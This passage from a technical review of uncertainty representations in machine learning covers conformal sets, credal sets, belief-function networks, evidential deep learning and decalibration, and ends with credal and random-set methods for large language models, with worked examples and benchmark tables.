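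3. Sort the scores and take the tenth lowest, say 0.2, as the threshold. For n scans and an error rate α, it is the score in position α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. For a new scan, keep every diagnosis whose probability is at least the threshold. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1 for benign, malignant and artefact give the set {benign, malignant}.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new scan is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scans is equally probable, then the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the correct diagnosis only if that rank is 10 or lower, which has a probability of 10%. In general,

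$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where X is the scan, Y its correct diagnosis and C the set. The classifier's own probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting this. A poor classifier just produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over patients. If nine patients in ten have easy scans and the method covers 95% of those, it can cover as few as 45% of the difficult ones and still average 90%. The guarantee also allows useless forecasts. A program that ignores the scan can meet it by listing every diagnosis nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

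The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. If the clinic buys a different scanner, the new scores may be lower overall, and the sets may miss far more than 10% of diagnoses. An engineer who knows how the mix of patients has changed can give more weight to the held-out cases that have become more common, but reweighting doesn't help with a kind of scan that never appears among them. If the uninformed classifier is confidently wrong about such a scan, the conformal set will contain a single wrong diagnosis, with nothing to indicate the error.

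### Conformal credal sets

Conformal methods can also produce sets of distributions. Caprio and colleagues use held-out scans with several annotators each, so that every scan has a distribution λ over diagnoses instead of one label. They score a candidate distribution by averaging the conformity scores E(x, k) of the diagnoses k, and keep every distribution that reaches a threshold τ:

$$c(x) = \Big\{\lambda : \sum_{k} \lambda_k E(x,k) \ge \tau\Big\}$$

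They choose τ from the held-out scores as before, so the set contains the annotators' distribution for a new scan with probability at least 1 − α. The set is closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. Credal methods have long been criticized for simply assuming that the set contains the true distribution, and this guarantee addresses that criticism. They then use the set to find the smallest group of diagnoses whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. With α and δ both at 0.05, this group contains the correct diagnosis at least 90.25% of the time, if the annotators' distribution is the true one.

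An awkward consequence of the formula is that if any distribution reaches the threshold, so does the one that is certain of the best-scoring diagnosis, because an average can't exceed its largest term. If benign and malignant both score 0.5, every mixture of them also scores 0.5. When τ is below 0.5, the interval for malignant is then 0 to 1, even for the well-informed classifier, whose data show that the probability is about 0.5. Javanmardi and colleagues have explored other scores, which need not have this consequence.

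Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin start instead from the conformal p-value of each diagnosis, roughly the share of held-out scores that are no higher than its own. If the highest p-value is 1, a condition called consonance, they treat the p-values as upper probabilities. Suppose the p-values are 1 for benign, 0.4 for malignant and 0.05 for artefact. These are the plausibilities of a belief function with masses of 0.6 on benign, 0.35 on "benign or malignant" and 0.05 on all three diagnoses together. The upper probabilities can be tested, since the correct diagnosis gets a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of cases.

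Conformal prediction therefore gives a guarantee that the other representations lack, but it doesn't replace them. If the well-informed and the uninformed classifier both give a scan 50% for benign and 50% for malignant, and have the same threshold, they produce the same conformal set, {benign, malignant}. The doctor still can't tell from the set whether she needs another kind of test or a classifier trained on more data, or how probable each diagnosis is. An engineer can improve on this by using a conformity score that accounts for the number of similar training examples, but that score has to come from some other representation of what the classifier doesn't know.

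## Neural classifiers that output belief functions or credal sets

A conformal set distinguishes a well-informed classifier from an uninformed one only if the score used to build the set reflects how much each classifier has learned about similar cases. Several groups have built neural networks meant to output this information directly, as a belief function, a Dirichlet distribution or a credal set.

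An ordinary network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. It does this for any image, including one unlike anything in the training data.

Most experiments on these networks test out-of-distribution detection. Researchers train a network on one collection of images, mix in images from another collection, and check whether the network is more uncertain about the unfamiliar ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The test is only a proxy, since a network can rank images well even if its probability intervals are wrong.

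### Random-set networks

A random-set network has an output for each of many sets of answers, which estimates the belief in that set. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues build one in *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023) by changing only the last layers and the loss function of an ordinary network. If a training scan is benign, the target is 1 for every set that contains "benign" and 0 for every other set.

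Ten classes have 1,013 sets with two or more members, and a hundred classes have about 10³⁰, so the designers choose a budget of sets before training:

1. A network that has already learned the classes turns each training image into a list of features, which a second program compresses to three numbers.
2. The program fits an ellipsoid around each class in this three-dimensional space, large enough to cover 95% of the class.
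3. It measures how much the ellipsoids in each candidate set overlap, as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together.
4. It keeps the K sets with the most overlap and adds all the single classes.

Manchingal and colleagues used 20 sets for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and 3,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Choosing the sets took two minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet. Limiting the number of sets also limits what the network can represent. If cats and trucks never overlap in the training data, the network will probably have no output for "cat or truck", even if a strange image could be either.

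The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE} + \alpha M_r + \beta M_s$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy. It treats each set as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises the network for giving low belief to a set that contains the right answer or high belief to one that doesn't. The other two terms push the outputs towards a valid belief function. $M_r$ penalises negative masses, and $M_s$ penalises masses that sum to more than 1. The weights α and β were both 0.001 in the best runs.

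Suppose that, for one scan, a trained network outputs beliefs of 0.5 for benign, 0.2 for malignant, 0.05 for artefact and 0.85 for "benign or malignant", the only set of more than one class that it scores. Möbius inversion gives that pair a mass of 0.85 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.15. The program would have set any negative mass to zero. The masses total 0.9, so it assigns the missing 0.1 to the set of all three classes. The pignistic transform splits each mass equally among the members of its set, which yields probabilities of 0.61 for benign, 0.31 for malignant and 0.08 for artefact. The interval for benign is 0.5 to 0.75, and its width of 0.25 is the network's measure of epistemic uncertainty.

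The reported results are good:

| | Random-set network | Deep ensemble | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.0484 | 0.0482 | 0.0669 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy, ImageNet | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.400 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
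| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against outdoor scenes | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, ImageNet against ImageNet-O | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

Manchingal and colleagues say that their network has the lowest calibration error, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble's is very slightly lower. They trained all the models with largely the same settings instead of tuning each one, which may have disadvantaged some of the competing models. The method also didn't help every type of network. A vision transformer using it reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 87.2% for the plain transformer.

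These AUROC scores use the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, an ordinary measure applied to a single distribution. The intervals themselves gave mixed results. Their average width increased, as it should, from 0.007 on CIFAR-10 test images to 0.260 on house numbers and 0.587 on outdoor scenes. But it increased only from 0.238 on ImageNet to 0.272 on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

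This training does not obviously make the network represent ignorance. Suppose 60% of scans of some kind are benign and 30% malignant. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 for benign, 0.3 for malignant and 0.9 for "benign or malignant", which leaves a mass of 0 for the pair. So the ideal output under this loss is an ordinary probability distribution, however few scans of that kind the network has seen. Bengs and colleagues found the same difficulty with losses for second-order distributions. The network assigns mass to larger sets only when its separate outputs fail to add up. This may well happen more often on unfamiliar images, where training did nothing to make the outputs agree, but the loss does not guarantee it.

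All the sets consist of known classes, so a random-set network also can't express that every known answer is wrong.

### Distance from known cases

Denœux's evidential classifier builds ignorance into its structure instead. It stores a number of prototypes, which are typical cases that it learns during training, and treats each one as a piece of evidence about the new case. If the new case is at distance $d_i$ from prototype $i$, that prototype supplies the mass function

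$$m_i(\{\omega_k\}) = u_{ik}\, s_i, \qquad m_i(\Omega) = 1 - s_i, \qquad s_i = a_i e^{-\gamma_i d_i^2}$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the prototype's degree of membership in class $k$, and $a_i$ and $\gamma_i$ determine how strong its evidence is and how fast it fades with distance. The classifier combines all these mass functions by Dempster's rule.

Suppose a scan is fairly close to a benign prototype, with $s$ = 0.6, and further from a malignant one, with $s$ = 0.3. The conflict is 0.18, and the combined masses are 0.51 on benign, 0.15 on malignant and 0.34 on the whole list. For a scan far from every prototype, each $s$ is close to 0 and nearly all the mass goes to the whole list. The classifier would then output an interval close to the vacuous one, as it should when it has little relevant evidence.

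The weak point is the measure of distance. Engineers usually place this classifier on top of an ordinary network and measure distance between the network's internal features. If that network gives a scan of the wrong organ nearly the same features as a benign scan, the classifier will confidently classify it as benign.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a similar name but works differently. The network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each class, called its evidence, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities:

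$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{K}{S}$$

If the network finds no evidence for any of three diagnoses, the Dirichlet distribution is flat and the uncertainty is 3/3 = 1. If it finds evidence of 12 for benign, 6 for malignant and 0 for artefact, S is 21 and the uncertainty is 3/21, or about 0.14. The same output can be read as a belief function with masses of 12/21 on benign, 6/21 on malignant and 3/21 on the set of all three diagnoses. The belief and plausibility of each diagnosis then form the same interval that Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model would give after 12 benign and 6 malignant cases, with s equal to the number of classes.

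In Walley's model, however, the 12 and the 6 are counts of real cases. Here they are outputs of a network trained to minimise a loss, and nothing ensures that they behave like counts. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) describes a test of whether they do, in which researchers trained evidential networks on data sets of different sizes and measured their average epistemic uncertainty on held-out cases of the same kind. More data made the networks more accurate, but their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The paper also proves, for a broad class of these methods, that the uncertainty would remain even with infinite data.

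This is strong evidence against the usual interpretation. By definition, more data reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a number that hardly changes between a small training set and a large one must measure something else. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the measure is relative rather than absolute. It may rank one case as more uncertain than another, but a value of 0.14 has no fixed meaning.

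*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies another fault. When the network outputs zero evidence for a training example, the gradient used to adjust its weights vanishes, so it can't learn from the examples where its uncertainty is highest.

Defenders now mostly make a weaker claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), for example, uses the method to estimate the relevance of search results from users' clicks. It accepts that the loss doesn't lead to a correct second-order distribution, but treats the output as a useful heuristic. It relies on an extra entropy term and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

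The heuristic's usefulness seems to depend on the task. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, an evidential network trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.938 at telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, not far below the best credal method's 0.957. On ImageNet, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods using the same type of network, and evidential methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. In selective prediction, where a network may decline the cases it is least sure of, they did consistently worse than a single ordinary network.

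### Credal sets from several networks

The simplest way to get a credal set is to train several ordinary networks and record the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class. This is the credal wrapper. With M networks, the bounds for class $k$ are

$$\underline{p}_k = \min_{m=1,\dots,M} p_{k,m}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = \max_{m=1,\dots,M} p_{k,m}$$

and the credal set contains every distribution that respects all the bounds. Suppose three networks classify a scan:

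| | Benign | Malignant | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Network 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Network 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.30 |

If the user needs a single distribution, the wrapper supplies the intersection probability, according to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026). The intersection probability puts every class the same fraction of the way from its lower bound to its upper bound, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here the fraction is 0.42, which gives probabilities of about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.15.

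The wrapper's set is larger than the networks' predictions justify. It includes the distribution (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), under which malignant is more probable than benign, although all three networks give benign the higher probability. Its width also depends on how many networks the engineer trains, since another network can widen the interval but never narrow it, and one extreme prediction is enough to set a bound. Credal ensembling, a variant of the method, therefore keeps only a chosen share of the predictions, those closest to a central one. There is no similar remedy when all the networks make the same mistake about a scan, which produces an interval that is narrow and wrong.

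In credal deep ensembles, each network outputs its own lower and upper probability for every class. The loss for the upper probabilities is cross-entropy over all the training examples, while the loss for the lower probabilities uses only the examples with the largest errors, typically the worst half. The upper bounds thus reflect an assumption that future cases will resemble the training data as a whole, while the lower bounds allow for cases like the hardest examples. But examples can be hard because the classes overlap, so some of the gap between the bounds may reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

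Credal Bayesian neural networks use several priors, with means drawn from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 2, and take every weighted average of the resulting predictions. The relative-likelihood method trains networks to fit the data less well than the best one by set amounts, to find how much their predictions can differ while remaining plausible.

All these methods require training several networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* reports that training one network on CIFAR-10 took about 36 minutes and training ten took nearly six hours. That is tolerable for small networks, but few users can retrain a large commercial model even once.

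### Decalibrating a single network

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* gets a credal set from one trained network. Decalibration, the opposite of calibration, adjusts the network's outputs to fit the data worse and stops when the likelihood of the training data falls below a fraction α of its original value. The probabilities it can reach within this limit form an interval.

Adding a constant t to the logit of class $k$ changes that class's probability from $p_k$ to

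$$p_k(t) = \frac{p_k e^{t}}{1 - p_k + p_k e^{t}}$$

The program looks for the lowest and highest values of t that satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\log p_{y_n}(t) - \log p_{y_n}(0)\big] \ge \log \alpha$$

where $y_n$ is the correct answer for training example n, and $p_{y_n}(t)$ is the probability that the shifted network gives to that answer. It does this once for each class and then applies the same two shifts to every new case.

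Suppose a two-class network is trained on ten similar scans, seven of them malignant, and gives each a 0.7 probability of malignancy. With α = 0.15, t can range from −1.27 to 1.52. These shifts turn 0.7 into 0.40 and 0.91, the same interval that the relative-likelihood method gave for seven successes in ten trials. For a new scan with an original probability of 0.5, the interval is 0.22 to 0.82. For one with 0.99, it is 0.965 to 0.998. If the network had trained on 1,000 such scans, 700 of them malignant, the shifts would be only about ±0.13, and the interval around 0.5 would be 0.47 to 0.53.

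The width therefore reflects how much training data there is overall, but not how many of the training scans resemble the new one. The formula uses only the network's original probability and the two shifts, so if a network gives 0.5 to both a familiar kind of scan and an unfamiliar one, it gives both the same interval. If it gives a probability of 0.99 for a scan of the wrong organ, the interval is still narrow. Löhr and colleagues, who also build their credal sets from relative likelihood, say that such a set should strictly reflect the training evidence, especially when data are scarce or test conditions change.

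Shifting all the logits at once would explore more possibilities. Finding the upper probabilities would still be a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably, but finding the lower probabilities would not be. The published method therefore shifts one logit at a time.

On CIFAR-10, where the votes of about 50 people per image served as the true distribution, decalibration gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than the credal wrapper, credal deep ensembles and credal Bayesian networks. It was better than the relative-likelihood method at high coverage and about equal at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was related, it roughly matched the best of the other methods. Its main advantage is that a user can reach almost any level of coverage by changing α, while most of the other methods can reach only part of the range.

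It was less good at detecting unfamiliar images. These are the AUROC scores of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Decalibration, α = 0.95 | Credal wrapper, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.885 | 0.957 |
| Places | 0.862 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.854 | 0.916 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 0.907 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet | 0.826 | 0.890 |

The deficit of 0.045 to 0.072 is small given that decalibration uses a single network. The choice of α matters much more. At α = 0.8, the score against house numbers falls to 0.744, and at 0.6 or below all the scores are under 0.5, which means the method rates familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. Lower values of α are therefore unsuitable for this task, although they make the sets more likely to contain the truth.

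Because the method needs only logits and some labelled examples, it also works with models that users can't retrain. One is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Nobody outside OpenAI has CLIP's training data, so the experiment used CIFAR-10's training images to compute the likelihoods. CLIP misclassified a picture of a ship in a dry dock, but the intervals were wide for every class. With labels in Swahili, CLIP's accuracy fell from 89% to 9% and its intervals became wide too.

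The method did worse on a medical example, where BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical literature, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence and narrow intervals. Ordinary CLIP classified the same image correctly, with wider intervals. One would expect this from a method that starts from the model's own confidence.

TabPFN is a model for tabular data that was trained on about 130 million artificial data sets. It makes predictions from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Tables rarely come with true probabilities, so the researchers trained a random forest, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth and drew labels from them. TabPFN's credal sets were small and often contained those probabilities. In a second experiment, using TabPFN's epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label next improved accuracy faster than choosing at random.

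### The same predictions as a credal set and as a distribution

Comparisons between credal and Bayesian methods usually involve different networks, so a better score may come from better training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoid this by deriving both representations from the same predictions. Each model produces between four and ten predictions for an image. The second-order distribution gives them equal weight, and the credal set uses the minimum and maximum predicted probability for each class, as the credal wrapper does.

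The experiments covered six families of models: deep ensembles, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, and two approximate Bayesian networks. They used 14 benchmarks, including photographs, ships and slides of lymph-node tissue, with 10 independent training runs for every model.

To rank images, one must reduce each representation to a number. Wang and colleagues used three measures for each. For the second-order distribution, they used mutual information, which measures disagreement with entropy; label-wise variance, which replaces entropy with squared error; and Wasserstein distance, which adds up how far the predictions lie from the most central distribution (the median when there are two classes).

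For the credal set, the entropy difference is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the width of the widest interval for any event. The generalised Hartley measure first finds masses from the lower probabilities by Möbius inversion, and then weights each set's mass by the logarithm of its size:

$$\mathrm{GH} = \sum_{A \subseteq \Omega} m(A)\, \log_2 |A|$$

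The generalised Hartley measure weights the mass on each set of answers by log₂ of the set's size, so mass on a single answer has weight 0 and mass on a pair has weight 1. The earlier intervals were 0.4 to 0.7 for benign, 0.2 to 0.5 for malignant and 0 to 0.2 for artefact. Their masses on the three pairs total 0.4, so the measure is 0.4. For the vacuous credal set, where all the mass is on the full set of three answers, the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

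These measures can disagree even in the simplest case, with two networks and two classes:

| Probabilities of "malignant" | Mutual information | Wasserstein distance | Generalised Hartley | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entropy difference assigns far more ignorance to the interval from 0.9 to 1 than to the one from 0.3 to 0.7, because entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near 1/2. It also gives the interval from 0.5 to 1 the same value as the vacuous one. Wang and colleagues point out that any credal set gets this maximum value if it contains both the uniform distribution and a distribution that puts probability 1 on one answer. The measure is still popular, and the decalibration experiments used it for their AUROC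 scores, so some of the weakness in those results may come from the measure.

The average AUROC scores over the six model families were as follows:

| Measure | Ships against other ships | Ships against corrupted images | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second-order distribution* | | | | |
| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
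| Label-wise variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| *Credal set* | | | | |
| Entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |

On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the best credal measure is 0.013 ahead of the best measure for second-order distributions. Changing the measure within either representation makes a difference of about 0.05. Comparing the generalised Hartley measure with mutual information makes credal sets look clearly better, while comparing the entropy difference with Wasserstein distance makes them look clearly worse.

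The generalised Hartley measure isn't always the best either. For models trained on pictures of clothing and tested against CIFAR-10, the entropy difference scored highest, at 0.931 against 0.917. The type of network can matter more than the representation or the measure. On ships against other ships, the generalised Hartley score ranged from 0.752 for one of the Bayesian networks to 0.940 for one of the ensembles that need less computation.

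The uncertainty measures performed almost equally well in selective prediction. Wang and colleagues withheld each model's most uncertain predictions and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. On CIFAR-10, the results were 0.9823 for Wasserstein distance, 0.9822 for the generalised Hartley measure, 0.9807 for mutual information and 0.9764 for the entropy difference. In statistical tests, Wasserstein distance did slightly better than the other measures on most of the data sets. Small gaps are expected because all the measures rank the same model's predictions, most of which are correct.

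The experiment compares ways of summarising the same few predictions, so it doesn't show that credal sets contain information that a second-order distribution lacks. Credal sets contain less information. If two networks in five disagree with the rest in the same way, instead of one, the Wasserstein distance doubles but the interval stays the same width. A Bayesian could also compute the range of the predictions and use it as a warning.

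The generalised Hartley measure is the best measure but takes the most computation, because it requires a lower probability for each of the $2^K$ subsets of K classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,024 such subsets, but ImageNet's thousand classes have far too many to compute the measure exactly. Maximum mean imprecision is also defined over all subsets, but it has an upper bound computable in time proportional to K.

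The larger benchmark by Hofman and colleagues supports the view that representation is secondary. On ImageNet, the best detectors of unfamiliar images included both credal methods and methods based on second-order distributions, and they clearly beat a single ordinary network. In selective prediction, the single network was hard to beat. Hofman and colleagues think that how the ensemble is built matters more for this task than how its uncertainty is represented.

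They also tested active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. On tabular data, no method did better than a single network that chose the examples where its top two answers were closest, and most did no better than choosing at random. Measures of total uncertainty generally did at least as well as measures of epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty should be ideal for this task because it is the part that more data can reduce. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it to choose examples.

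### Why random sets are missing from the comparison

Wang and colleagues left out random-set networks and Dirichlet models because there is no general way to construct either from an arbitrary model's predictions. The probabilities from five networks give a range for each class, but not the mass that belongs on "benign or malignant". A random-set network has to learn those masses, so a comparison with it would mix the effect of the representation with the effect of the training. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) leaves out random-set networks because they need labels recoded as belief functions, which its experimental setting doesn't allow.

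The main evidence for random-set networks comes from their designers. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) proposes comparing all these methods by converting their outputs to credal sets. Her metric combines the distance between the set and the correct answer with a penalty for imprecision. This puts every method on one scale, but which model scores best can depend on how heavily the evaluator chooses to weight imprecision.

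### Expected values for other payoffs

These networks all output masses, evidence or probability bounds for classes, and none reports lower previsions for general payoffs. The experiments measure accuracy, coverage and the ranking of uncertain cases. The October 2026 method of Löhr and colleagues comes closest to reporting lower previsions, since it minimises the worst expected loss over a credal set, but it outputs only a single forecast for one chosen loss.

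A user can still calculate lower previsions from some of the networks' outputs. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a scan is benign, costs 1 if it is malignant, and pays nothing otherwise. The random-set network assigns masses of 0.5 to "benign", 0.2 to "malignant", 0.05 to the remaining diagnosis, 0.15 to "benign or malignant" and 0.1 to the whole list. Assigning each mass to the worst outcome in its set gives a lower prevision of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the doctor should be willing to pay up to 0.05 for the bet.

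The credal wrapper loses information at this step. The bet's expected value is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 under the three networks' predictions, so it is at least 0.05 under any weighted average of them. But the wrapper's intervals also allow the probabilities (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), which give an expected value of −0.05, so a doctor who relied on the intervals would refuse the bet. An engineer can avoid this by storing the separate predictions and using the lowest expected value among them, which takes almost no extra work. This isn't possible with decalibration, because it finds each class's bounds separately.

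Such prices would not necessarily be reliable. The closest test is Fröhlich and Williamson's experiment with survey data, but its sets described differences between US states rather than a network's lack of training data.

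## Imprecise probabilities for large language models

A large language model can answer questions on almost any subject, and it can also reply that it doesn't know. Models differ widely in how often they do so. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) includes a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in its index of model ability. The test penalises wrong guesses, and the firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm's articles of October and November 2026 gave these rates:

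| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly. At a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and at 4%, to about 2. A low rate alone proves little, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The October version of the index counts both accuracy and not guessing, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

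A system can decline at the right moments only if it has some signal of what the model doesn't know. A single probability is a poor signal for the same reason as with the two scan classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have tried to get lower and upper probabilities from language models by training them on sets of words, by comparing several fine-tuned versions of a model, and by prompting the models to state them.

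### Belief functions over tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so it is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a belief function, as in the random-set image classifiers. The paper's example is completing the sentence "Joe likes to play" with "baseball" or "basketball". A belief function can put a mass of 0.5 on each word if Joe likes both equally, or all the mass on the pair if there is no evidence about which he likes.

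A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so the designers choose 8,000 of them before training. An existing model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and a clustering program groups tokens whose embeddings are close. The resulting sets include "cattle, sheep", "quiet, calm, quietly" and "delight, pleasure, pleased, proud, pride". About 70% have two to four members, while the largest has 162, including punctuation marks and symbols. The last layer of the model being trained has 40,000 outputs, one for each token and one for each set. Training uses the same kind of targets and loss as the image classifiers.

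Mubashar and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with and without the new layer. On OpenBookQA's multiple-choice science questions, the random-set version raised accuracy from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2, and from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in its own words, they scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and the scores rose by 0.01 to 0.05. Llama 2's gain, from 0.69 to 0.71, is no larger than the difference between using 4,000 sets (0.68) and 16,000 sets (0.66).

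Mubashar and colleagues also tested whether the model represents its ignorance, which better answers don't show. They replaced the questions in CoQA with questions from other examples, and the answer options in OpenBookQA with random ones. The average width of the probability interval rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on CoQA, but only from 0.00 to 0.02 on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA result is discouraging because random options usually include no correct answer, yet the model still gave its choice an almost exact probability. The entropy of ordinary Llama 2 rose from 0.39 to 0.90 on CoQA and from 0.75 to 1.10 on OpenBookQA. Relative to how much the values vary between questions, entropy separates the altered questions from the originals about as well as interval width does. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their method with other uncertainty methods, which they considered too different.

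As with the image classifiers, the choice of sets limits what the model can express. It can use one of its sets to express doubt between "cattle" and "sheep", but someone who doesn't know a fact is often unsure between answers whose words have little in common, and the model may have no set for those.

### One question and five adapters

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, from August 2026, uses ordinary probabilities from five versions of one model. Each version has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original model stays fixed. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, the parts of the network they modify, and the random sample of a shared training set used to train them. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that the five versions give it. The system returns a single answer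 only when that answer's lower probability exceeds every rival's upper probability, which is the test used in interval dominance. Otherwise it returns all the answers that the test hasn't eliminated.

In one example from CoQA, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what they make for the event. The adapters, here fitted to Llama 3.1, gave these probabilities to the first token of the answer:

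| First token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| special | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.029 to 0.938 |
| Special | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.013 to 0.847 |
| food | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.005 to 0.044 |
| They | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.037 |

No token's lower probability exceeds the upper probabilities of the others, so all four remain after the test. The adapters' predictions differ mainly in capitalization.

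The system therefore compares complete answers. It extends up to eight partial answers at a time, and drops a partial answer if its highest probability under any adapter is below the lowest probability of the best finished answer. This search produced nine answers, which reduced to five when the system ignored capitals, punctuation and articles. When prompted to compare the meanings of these five answers, all five adapters classified them as the same.

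Let $P_m(c)$ be the total probability that adapter $m$ gives to all the answers with meaning $c$. The search doesn't write out every possible answer, so each adapter also has some unexplored probability, $u_m$. Any meaning could turn out to have a share of it, so the method adds all of it to every upper bound:

$$\underline{P}(c) = \min_m P_m(c), \qquad \overline{P}(c) = \max_m \big[P_m(c) + u_m\big]$$

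The five adapters assigned probabilities of 0.855, 0.785, 0.872, 0.776 and 0.797 to the single meaning. Its lower probability is the smallest of these, 0.776, so an answer that the search missed could have a probability of at most 0.224. The system answered, and the five answers it had grouped under that meaning included the reference answer, "special holiday meals".

In practice this rule is close to a threshold of 1/2, although its designers present it as free of thresholds. When the search finds only one meaning, the unexplored probability is 1 minus the probability of that meaning, so the system answers exactly when the lower probability is at least 1/2. Across all the open-ended tests, the full rule agreed with this threshold on at least 98.4% of questions. Under gamma-maximin, 1/2 is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses κ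 times as much, the threshold is κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 4, the Llama system answered 16% of CoQA questions, all correctly, instead of 40%.

### When the credal models answer

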